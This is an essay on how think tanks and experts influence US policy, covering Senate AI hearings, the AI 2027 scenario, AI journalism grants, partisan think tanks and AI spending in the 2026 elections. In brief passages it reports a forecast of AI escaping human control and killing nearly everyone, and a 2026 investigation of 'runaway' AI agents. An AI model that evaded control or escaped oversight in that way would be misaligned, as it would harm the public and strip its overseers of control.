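
Economists had argued for competition in telecommunications long before the 1990s, and in June 1994 large majorities in the House passed bills to extend it. The remaining dispute was largely between local and long-distance telephone companies over when each could enter the other's market. The Economic Strategy Institute, whose founder valued "closing ability", published three reports on telecommunications competition in June and July 1995, after the House Commerce Committee had approved its bill in May. By then, a report could still give members of Congress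 arguments for one group of companies, but it was too late to persuade them that competition was worth considering.

Research had even less chance to influence the tax cut. George W. Bush had campaigned on it since 1999, and congressional negotiators reached a deal in May 2001, four months after he took office. Most members of Congress knew before the debate whether they wanted a large tax cut, so an estimate of its effects mainly helped the side it supported.

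But some details were still open. In July 2000 the economists David Ellwood and Jeffrey Liebman argued in a paper that the tax code treated middle-income parents worse than poorer or richer ones. The final law doubled the child tax credit in stages. The paper may have helped, but a larger credit was already popular with both parties.

*The Policy Roles of Experts* (Rich 2004) presents the 1996 welfare law as a case in which researchers had a large effect because they started early. The law addressed criticisms that Charles Murray had made twelve years earlier in *Losing Ground*, and drew on proposals that other researchers had developed in between. Academics had derided Murray's book, so starting early seems to have mattered more in this case than being trusted by scholars.

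These cases suggest that experts influence the substance of a policy most while officials are still defining the problem and listing options. Later, experts are often more visible but mostly supply arguments to people who have already chosen sides. Since Rich chose a few prominent debates, the pattern may not hold for obscure bills, on which many legislators have no position until the final week. People can also easily overrate early ideas, because they remember the ones that became law and forget the hundreds that were never adopted.

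### Who testified to the Senate about AI

AI was a new issue for most senators when a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on its oversight in 2023 and 2024. By Rich's account, this should have been a good time for outside experts. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from the 21 witnesses.

Eight of the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings worked for technology companies, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Five were academics, three represented the media, one was New Hampshire's secretary of state, and none represented a think tank. Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry. The sixteen doesn't match the total of 21, and the ten apparently include two professors with company ties, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio.

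Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET, an AI policy organization, testified at the sixth hearing, which was about insiders' perspectives. She had been on OpenAI's board, and that experience seems to have been the main reason for her invitation, though her position at CSET probably helped.

The lack of think tanks is more surprising because most of these hearings explored a subject in general. Political Science Now's *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?* describes a study that predicted committees would invite more research organizations to such hearings, and more of the groups a law would affect to hearings on a specific bill. But on AI, the affected companies were present from the start. Senators may have believed that only the companies understood the technology, or wanted famous witnesses.

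Leach argues that senators adopted the companies' assumptions. At the first hearing, for example, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, spoke of "enormously productive uses" such as curing cancer, without the qualification. The similarity doesn't prove that the testimony changed anyone's mind, since optimism about technology is common among American politicians. Leach also sees technology companies' power as a central problem and chose the quotations to illustrate three themes, so a researcher with different concerns might have found more evidence of scepticism.

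The count leaves out other hearings, closed meetings and papers that staff read in private. It also misses cases where someone else presented a think tank's ideas. Bengio and Stuart Russell, another academic witness, worried about catastrophic risks, as many AI policy organizations do. Their scientific reputations may have made them more useful messengers than anyone from a think tank. LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks* links polarization with invitations for think tanks to testify, so Congress may invite more of them if AI becomes a partisan issue.

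### An open letter and a scenario

Bengio and Russell had also signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. Four months later, both testified at the second hearing, where Blumenthal mentioned the experts who wanted a pause. Leach quotes his response: "I don't think it's going to happen." The letter had reached the chairman of a Senate subcommittee faster than most research does. He rejected its central demand but took the two signatories' concerns seriously enough to hear their testimony.

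*AI 2027* reached a more senior official, Vice President JD Vance, even sooner. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published this scenario in April 2025. It describes month by month how companies might automate AI research and lose control of the resulting AI, which kills nearly everyone in one of the two endings. Kevin Roose wrote about it in the New York Times on the day it came out. In May, Vance told the Times columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read it. When asked about pausing AI development, Vance worried that China might not pause too.

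Experts were divided. Bengio recommended the scenario, while Ali Farhadi, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told Roose that the forecast did not seem to be based on scientific evidence. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a detailed critique of the forecasting models behind it, arguing that they assumed a growth curve with little justification and that this assumption was a major reason the predicted dates were so early. The forecasters accepted some of the criticism and changed their models.

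In late 2025 they moved their forecast dates later. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" moved them sharply earlier, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one leading company. All of its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at 50%.

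Forecasters may respect the authors for publicly changing their minds, but a busy official is more likely to remember the year in the title, and a hostile one can quote whichever forecast looks worst. The publicity therefore tied the authors' credibility to that year. They will have earned a kind of trust that press coverage can't provide if AI matches the best researchers in 2027, but many people who heard of the scenario will also remember if it clearly doesn't.

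The scenario was also a forecast rather than a set of policy proposals, so an official who found it convincing would still have needed somebody to explain what the government could do. Even little-known organizations could benefit from the attention if they had a draft law on reporting AI accidents or inspecting companies.

### Grants to AI journalism

AI policy organizations usually get into the news by persuading reporters that they have something interesting to say. Some of these organizations' donors also fund the reporters. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022, places early-career journalists in newsrooms and pays them. In October 2026 it promised much larger sums directly to news organizations, as first reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026).

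The Tarbell Center plans to spend $10 million on grants for AI journalism by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) describes a programme open to newsrooms, media ventures and reporting series. The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and NPR will also get $250,000 for a desk that covers power and influence. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the center had committed only about $400,000 in the previous four years, in grants of $1,000 to $20,000. New grants will usually be $50,000 to $500,000. The center's priorities include the leading AI companies and how they and their political allies influence regulation.

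Arguments over this money had begun a year earlier. In 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticized it. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained to NBC because the reporter was a Tarbell fellow. The center's donors included the Future of Life Institute, which NBC's story mentioned, and NBC added a disclosure. Cillian Crosson, who runs the center, replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting without addressing its findings.

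Crosson's reply is partly fair, because the complaint does not mean the story was false. People at several news organizations told Tani that their own editors directed the fellows, and some fellows had written stories that were positive about AI or critical of Anthropic. Tani still thought editors should hesitate before accepting journalists paid by an outside group with a point of view, at a time when trust in the press is very low. Semafor, his employer, had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* made the same complaint more sharply. It conceded that fellows' stories are fact-checked as usual, but argued that the money helps their coverage reach more people.

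The disclosure at NBC concerned one of the center's smaller donors. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in grants to the center from 2022 to 2026, with less than 1 percent from the Future of Life Institute and 89 percent from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient also funds many of the organizations that an AI reporter might call for comment. It could therefore be funding part of a reporter's salary and the salary of an expert quoted in the story, even if neither person has discussed the story with a donor.

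The center says it doesn't let donors interfere in its work and doesn't interfere in the newsrooms it supports. It also names everyone who gives more than $10,000 and asks its partners to disclose its support. These rules should limit pressure on individual stories. But the grants are meant to increase coverage of one subject, and the rules can't prevent that. A researcher could look for a further effect by checking whether reporters on Tarbell grants quote Coefficient's grantees more often than their colleagues on the same beat do.

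The dispute reached NPR after the October announcement. In November its public editor, McBride (2026), wrote about the podcast in a column, *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal*. Roose had covered *AI 2027* eighteen months before the grant, so his interest in the subject preceded the money. He told Semafor that the center had not interfered when it worked with Newton's earlier publication, Platformer.

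AI companies pay for journalism too. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calculates that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google. Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, opposes vetting donors for their politics, because a newsroom that refused some donors would seem to endorse the rest. On that view, it was right for NPR to take Tarbell's money and for other newsrooms to take OpenAI's. But few readers will keep track of funders on both sides of the AI debate, as they would then have to.

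### Whether AI leaves time for slow research

Studies of newspapers and hearings in the 1990s suggest that publicity will get AI policy organizations access quickly, but that commentary late in a legislative debate will add little to their credibility. A widely read scenario or a podcast interview can get an organization's director a meeting with a senator within weeks. If the organization then spends the last month before a vote publishing opinion pieces, its allies will quote them, but undecided staff may start to see it as just another advocate. This is an inference from the older research, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI organizations. Researchers could test it by asking the same congressional aides to rate several organizations before and after a major AI bill, then comparing the organizations that campaigned on the bill with those that did not.

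Many people who work on AI would object that they don't have time to wait. A welfare law came twelve years after Murray's book, and Enthoven's 1989 articles came nine years after *Health Plan*. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right, AI could match the best human researchers before a study that starts today has gone through peer review. A careful paper on the dangers of a particular model may come out after people have stopped using that model.

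The objection is right about research that goes out of date quickly, such as measurements of what AI systems can do. Organizations should publish that research fast. But much of what a legislator needs to know changes more slowly. Aviation, medicine and banking already provide evidence on old questions such as whether companies hide accidents when reporting is voluntary, how an agency can inspect a firm that knows more than the agency does, and who should pay when software causes harm. An institute can study these questions before any bill exists and update the technical details when one appears.

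Research can also be quick. METR began investigating OpenAI's runaway agents in late July 2026 and published in August, while officials were still working out what had happened and why. Its investigators could work quickly because they already knew how to examine an AI system's reasoning and had thought about what questions to ask in such an investigation.

If AI progresses as fast as these forecasters expect, officials will also have less time to decide, and organizations will have fewer chances to reach them first. AEI's study of the supersonic transport was only a few days late in 1971. An AI organization could avoid that mistake by having its proposals ready before the next accident, because legislators may look for ideas for only a few weeks afterwards.

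## What happens when think tanks align with parties

A party-aligned think tank regularly supplies one party with policy and analysis, whether or not the two have formal ties. An organization that works closely with one party will learn more about what legislators are planning, which it needs to know to have its proposals ready before the next AI accident. That party's politicians tend to trust the think tank more, and their opponents less. Political scientists disagree about whether such think tanks mainly result from the growing distance between Republicans and Democrats or help cause it.

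### What each side gets

In many democracies, parties run their own think tanks, often with public money, and former ministers work there until their party returns to power. American parties need the same help, but they have to get it from think tanks that private donors fund and no party controls. The political scientist E. J. Fagan described the resulting exchange to Grossmann (2024) in *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*.

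The party gets what Fagan calls "surrogate staff", who draft its proposals, estimate their costs, supply arguments for them and take government jobs when it wins. The think tank gets access to the people who write bills and a chance to change the party, whose leaders are often less ideological than the think tank's donors. The public plays little part in this exchange. Fagan noticed that some very influential think tanks had YouTube videos with only about a thousand views.

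Fagan's main example is the 2010 health insurance law. Heritage had proposed the requirement to buy insurance two decades earlier, but Democrats needed a version they could support. The liberal think tank CAP hired Tom Daschle, the Democrats' former Senate leader, who spent much of the next four years working on one. Then, in January 2010, Democrats lost the sixtieth Senate vote they needed to overcome a filibuster. According to Fagan, staff at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a progressive think tank, wrote a 13-step memo on how to complete the legislation through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. The White House took that approach.

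Fagan thinks the law's design and passage would have been different without the think tanks. That is plausible for the design, which took years. It is less certain for the procedure, because Democrats had already kept reconciliation available in their 2009 budget and had strong reasons to look for another way to pass the bill.

### Whether alignment makes the analysis worse

*Information Wars* (Fagan, 2020) compared what four party-aligned think tanks and various non-partisan sources predicted about five policy proposals, including the 2017 tax cut. Four non-partisan groups expected the tax cut to make the economy between 0.4 and 0.85 percent larger in 2027. AEI estimated 0.92 percent for the Senate's version. Heritage predicted 2.2 percent in the long run and expected most of that within ten years. CBPP opposed the bill but used the average of the four non-partisan forecasts.

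Heritage's estimates were to the right of the non-partisan ones in all five cases. CAP's were to the left in two but to the right in another. CBPP's never departed from the non-partisan consensus, although it emphasized the effects that progressives care about, such as who would lose money. Five cases can't represent everything these organizations publish, and Fagan picked proposals important enough to attract competing estimates. But CBPP is a counterexample to the idea that a think tank has to distort its numbers to be useful to a party.

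Slanted numbers can also backfire. In 2013 Heritage estimated that giving legal status to 11 million undocumented immigrants would cost $5.3 trillion. The figure covered fifty years and every level of government, or about $106 billion a year, but reporters compared it with the official ten-year estimate for the whole immigration bill. Within two days, a Washington Post blogger listed serious errors in the method. He then reported that one co-author had written a dissertation arguing that Latino immigrants had persistently lower IQs. The co-author resigned from Heritage that week.

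### Polarized legislators as customers

Bertelli and Wenger (2009), in *Demanding Information*, argue that polarization creates demand for think tanks. In their theory, each member of a congressional committee already has a preferred policy and wants to persuade colleagues, who will discount a bare assertion. A study makes her argument more credible. She can get one just by calling a think tank, which gives its research away because it wants an advocate for the policy. When members' preferences are further apart, they have more to argue about, and each side wants its own studies. People who notice this demand start think tanks to meet it.

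A study can be biased in this sense without containing a false number. Suppose economists estimate that a rule on reporting AI accidents would cost the industry $50 million a year, but the true figure could be anywhere from $20 million to $80 million. One think tank could accurately write that the rule could cost as little as $20 million, and another that it could cost as much as $80 million.

Bertelli and Wenger contrast their theory with an earlier model by the political scientist Randall Calvert, in which a decision maker wants advice on which of two policies is better. Let *p* be the chance that a neutral adviser recommends policy A when A is better. An adviser biased towards A recommends it with probability *p* to the power 1/*b*, where *b* measures the bias. If *p* is 0.6, a neutral adviser (*b* = 1) recommends A 60 percent of the time and one with *b* = 5 about 90 percent of the time.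 Calvert found that a biased adviser can be useful because the decision maker learns a lot on the rare occasions when she recommends against her bias.

The legislator in Bertelli and Wenger's account has already decided which policy to support. She wants a think tank whose bias, *b*, is so large that its study will always support her, and she learns nothing from the study about which policy is better. Her colleagues still have to find the study believable, so a think tank gains by hiring trained researchers and sending drafts to outside experts. Its ideal reputation is for sound methods and predictable conclusions. Doberstein's Canadian analysts rated sources they saw as ideological less credible, but unlike the legislator, they were not looking for support for a position they already held.

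Bertelli and Wenger tested the theory by comparing the number of American think tanks founded from 1903 to 2003 with the distance between the parties in House votes. Their think tank data came partly from Rich. They found that more think tanks opened when the parties were further apart, even after controlling for long-term trends and the other ways donors could have used their money.

They acknowledge that their data, like Rich's growth curves, leave out think tanks that closed. A bigger difficulty is that the parties were also far apart in the early 1900s, when few people founded think tanks, so much of the result probably comes from the decades after 1970. Conservative donors and the breakdown of the old consensus could also explain the growth in those decades. National totals also can't show that any legislator asked for a study.

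### Whether think tanks polarized Congress

Fagan argues that think tanks in turn influence Congress. Politicians began to polarize in the late 1970s, long before voters did, so he looks for a cause close to the politicians. In his account, conservatives in government in the early 1970s consulted neutral experts, who gave them moderate options such as an environmental protection agency. After Heritage was founded, they could get conservative options from it.

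He measured polarization by the gap between the average Democrat's and the average Republican's voting record. On the usual scale, the gap stayed between 0.50 and 0.60 from 1933 to 1978 and reached 0.85 in 2015–16. He counted 856 appearances by Heritage, AEI, CAP and CBPP at congressional hearings from 1973 to 2016, and 20,635 citations of them by two national newspapers and two news agencies from 1977 on. Heritage was the only one whose revenue he could reconstruct for the whole period.

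Heritage's revenue and polarization have a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit, but almost anything that grew steadily over those years, such as the price of a cinema ticket, would also correlate strongly with polarization. Fagan therefore removed the long-term trend from each series and checked whether they still moved together. Heritage's revenue then explained 37 percent of the variation in polarization in the same Congress and 29 percent in the next one, two years later. Polarization's relationship with later revenue was weaker and could have been chance. Testimony explained 21 percent of the variation in polarization in the following Congress and almost none in the same one. Newspaper citations had little relationship with polarization once he had removed the trend.

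This order of events fits Fagan's theory, but the period covers only 22 Congresses, and one exceptional Congress may account for a good part of the timing. When Republicans took over in 1995, they called many researchers from Heritage and AEI to support their programme, and polarization rose sharply.

Testimony is also an ambiguous measure, because committees invite the witnesses. A newly elected chairman who is more partisan than the last one may invite Heritage before he has cast many votes. Testimony would then rise before polarization even if no witness changed anyone's mind, as Bertelli and Wenger's theory would predict.

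The revenue figures have a similar problem. A businessman might give $5 million to Heritage in 1993 and the same amount to hard-line candidates in 1994. Heritage's revenue would rise before polarization did, but the donor would have caused both. Better evidence would come from a change in a think tank's income unrelated to politics, such as a large bequest that arrived when a donor happened to die.

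Fagan himself has become more cautious about causation. In *Elite Polarization and Partisan Think Tanks* (2022), he concludes that the correlation is so close that think tanks are probably a mechanism through which other forces polarized politics. He told Grossmann that a naive reading of the graph would imply that think tanks were the only cause, which nobody could believe. On this view, donors and activists supplied the pressure, and think tanks turned it into bills that the other party would vote against.

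Zachary Albert's book *Partisan Policy Networks* (2025) treats research organizations as party allies and political advocates. If a party includes its donors, activists and think tanks as well as its politicians, then whether the think tanks or the party moved first is partly a question of which part of the party moved first. This makes a simple answer less likely, but it is still necessary to check when each part moved.

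### Congress's own experts

Congress used to get more of its analysis from its own staff. Besides the Congressional Research Service, it had the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, and the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised on science and technology. In 1995 Congress abolished the technology office, and the three together lost about a quarter of their staff. Committees lost about a third of theirs. Budget cuts after 2011 took another 12 percent from the remaining research offices.

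Party-aligned think tanks were growing at the same time. LegBranch reports that the three largest conservative ones came to have more money than the budget office and the research service combined, while the three largest progressive ones grew from very little to more than $100 million a year.

Fagan counted witnesses from Harvard, Stanford and Yale to check whether Congress had needed more outside help of every kind. Their number fell from about seven per hundred hearings to three over the period, while the number from Brookings stayed between one and two. Committees therefore seem to have wanted partisan advice in particular, although three universities are a small sample of the neutral experts they could have called.

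Fagan thinks this was partly deliberate. In the late 1980s Heritage published a book, with a foreword by Newt Gingrich, arguing that an "Imperial Congress" had grown too powerful. Gingrich led the House when it made the 1995 cuts. But Republicans had also promised to reduce spending, so the book doesn't prove that they meant to silence neutral experts.

Congress would naturally have turned to the Office of Technology Assessment to learn about AI. Without it, members depend more on companies and outside organizations, including the Horizon fellows in their offices, and have fewer neutral colleagues to check what they hear.

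### Who cites whom

The best recent evidence on partisan sourcing comes from citations. In *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) collected about 2 million American policy documents, written by more than 200 think tanks and 100 government bodies from 1998 to September 2021. Like McGann, they define think tanks broadly, including those affiliated with universities. They classified 72 think tanks as left-leaning, 49 as right-leaning and 104 as non-ideological, using the organizations' positions on bills, their membership of a conservative network and the wording of their mission statements.

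Government bodies rely heavily on think tanks for policy documents that draw on scientific papers. When they cited such a document, it came from a think tank more often than from any other source. In Congress, think tanks supplied nearly 58 percent of them. The cited policy documents that referred to no scientific papers usually came from other government bodies.

Congressional committees also preferred think tanks on their own side. When Democrats controlled the House, the odds that a committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 50 percent higher than under Republicans, and the odds for a right-leaning one were about 20 percent lower. These comparisons account for the document's subject and trends over time. In the Senate, Democratic control raised the odds of citing a left-leaning think tank by about 38 percent but made no clear difference to citations of right-leaning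 ones. Citations of non-ideological think tanks did not change clearly with party control in either chamber.

The absolute changes are small because most committee documents cite no think tank. For example, if 3 percent of House documents cited a left-leaning think tank under Republicans, a 50 percent rise in the odds would bring that to about 4.5 percent. Committees may also cite research they don't believe.

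Think tanks are much more partisan when they cite one another. Left-leaning ones cited others on the left about ten times as often as they cited the right. Right-leaning ones cited their own side more than twice as often as they cited the left. Kim and colleagues conclude that the left is more insular and that its growing insularity has driven most of the increase in polarization among think tanks since 1998.

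The first half of that conclusion depends on how much each side published. Suppose the left had published three documents for every one from the right, and everyone chose what to cite at random. Left-leaning authors would then cite their own side three times as often as the other, and right-leaning authors would cite their own side only a third as often. For a fair comparison, the table divides each observed ratio by the ratio that chance would produce at several invented levels of output, taking the right's "more than twice" as exactly two.

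| Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one | Left's preference for its own side, relative to chance | Right's preference for its own side, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 6.7 | 3 |
| 2.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 6 |

If every think tank published the same amount, the 72 organizations on the left and 49 on the right would produce documents in the ratio shown in the second row, and the left would still be more insular. If the left published a little over twice as many documents as the right, the two sides would be equally insular, and at any higher ratio the right would be more insular. The raw ratios of ten and two therefore don't show which side is more insular.

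Changes in how much each side publishes could also affect the trend. Over the period, both left-leaning and right-leaning think tanks increasingly cited the left, which would happen if the left's share of all documents grew and preferences stayed the same. Kim and colleagues checked that organizations entering the database had not produced the trend, but existing organizations may also have grown at different rates. Their finding that think tanks in general increasingly cite their own side is better supported, because they confirmed it with a measure that accounts for each side's size.

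### Why citing science may not win over the other side

Think tank documents that cite scientific papers are less likely to cite only their own side, especially when those papers are among the most cited in their field. An organization could easily conclude that citing more papers from good journals would get both parties to consider its work.

Kim and colleagues warn that they found only a correlation. Some topics attract both more science and less partisanship. A paper on hospital infections will cite medical journals and borrow from anyone with good data, while a paper on who should pay for health insurance will cite fewer studies and more allies. The researchers compared documents from the same think tank and controlled for year and broad subject, which rules out some explanations. But both of those papers fall under "health", so differences between narrower topics could still produce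 the result. Authors who read widely may also be more likely to cite both scientists and opponents.

Even where the pattern holds, science mainly led both sides to cite more non-ideological sources, such as RAND and the National Bureau of Economic Research, rather than each other. A conservative institute and a progressive one may therefore share a source without reading each other's work. An AI policy organization can realistically aim to be a source that both sides cite, but this depends on both sides seeing it as non-ideological, which a list of references can't guarantee.

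### Whether AI divides the parties

In 2026, AI divided each party internally more than it divided the parties from each other, except on data centres. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, describes Newsweek's scores for every member of Congress, from 1 for an AI sceptic to 5 for a booster. Scores were mixed within both parties on most questions, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

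The organizations spending money on AI politics have mostly tried to stay on good terms with both parties. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that each group has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

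AI super PACs have funded ads with conflicting partisan messages. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one ad praising a Democrat in Utah who "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Voters in one state rarely see the other's ads, but congressional staff and reporters can look up both.

Other projects address one party. In late 2025 the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump White House, began a $10 million initiative on AI. In July 2026 Public First's advocacy group started a $15 million project. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as an effort to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. The spending suggests that the group thinks Republicans can be persuaded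 to support safeguards.

AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the two main networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, and only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Most of the money therefore went into contests between candidates of the same party.

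The largest of these was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Public First spent about $15 million to support Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat him. Sledge puts the networks' combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result can't show that Democratic voters rejected the issue.

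Public First also supported Republicans. It spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques's primary in Alabama and $263,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts's in Nebraska, but it spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans in Colorado. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that in November Ricketts kept his seat, while Marques and Evans lost. Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", also lost, although groups linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on her.

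Most Republicans that either network supported in close races lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats did well generally and won control of Congress, so these losses are weak evidence of what voters thought about AI. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, which is better evidence of their views on data centres, though those measures concerned buildings and electricity more than the safety of AI models.

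Political spending suggests that AI may become a more partisan issue. By Newsweek's count, which covers a narrower set of spending, groups promoting AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. If candidates come to expect money from one side and attacks from the other, positions that now vary within each party could become party positions.

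Research organizations are mostly separate from these networks, and those with charitable status cannot legally campaign for candidates, but a politician might not make the distinction. A Republican who has been attacked by Public First and knows that Anthropic supports it could easily distrust an evaluator with former Anthropic staff, even if the evaluator had nothing to do with the ads.

### When power changes hands

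After the 2026 elections, Democrats will take over the congressional committees in January 2027, while Donald Trump will remain president until January 2029. A think tank aligned with Republicans will keep its allies in the White House and federal agencies but lose the committee chairs who might have invited it to testify. If the pattern in the House from 1998 to 2021 continues, committees will cite left-leaning think tanks more and right-leaning ones somewhat less.

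An organization aligned with Democrats gains access to those chairs, and some of its staff will probably get committee jobs. It could help plan hearings and investigations and write the first drafts of bills. But a new AI law needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto, and most bills also need sixty votes in the Senate. The organization would have the least access to the Republicans whose support the bill needs.

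A non-ideological organization gives up the jobs and early drafts that come with loyalty to a party. In return, it can expect policymakers to use its work more steadily, since committees cited non-ideological think tanks about equally often under either party. This benefit should be largest for an organization that both parties already know, such as RAND. Both parties may ignore a new institute even if neither distrusts it.

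A think tank can also lose access while its party is in power, because parties change. People at AEI told Fagan that they were no longer insiders in the Republican Party after Trump's supporters became dominant. AEI could have appointed a president from that wing but chose a more academic one, and it has hired some Democrats. An AI organization that attached itself to Republicans who favour light regulation could lose its access if the wing that signed the Humans First letter became dominant, even if the party lost no seats.

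Some organizations may try to work with both parties through separate projects, as Public First does. For a research group, this could mean writing two versions of a paper on AI accidents, one with a section on states' rights for conservative offices and one with a section on workers' safety for progressive offices. Both could be honest if they had the same findings and recommendation. This approach becomes risky when the versions make different claims about the evidence, because staff from both parties may compare them.

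Older party-aligned think tanks could wait for their party to return to power, as the Center for American Progress did from 2003 until Democrats won the White House in 2008. An AI policy organization that expects machines to match the best human researchers in 2027 can't plan on five years in opposition, so it will have to work with whoever holds office now.
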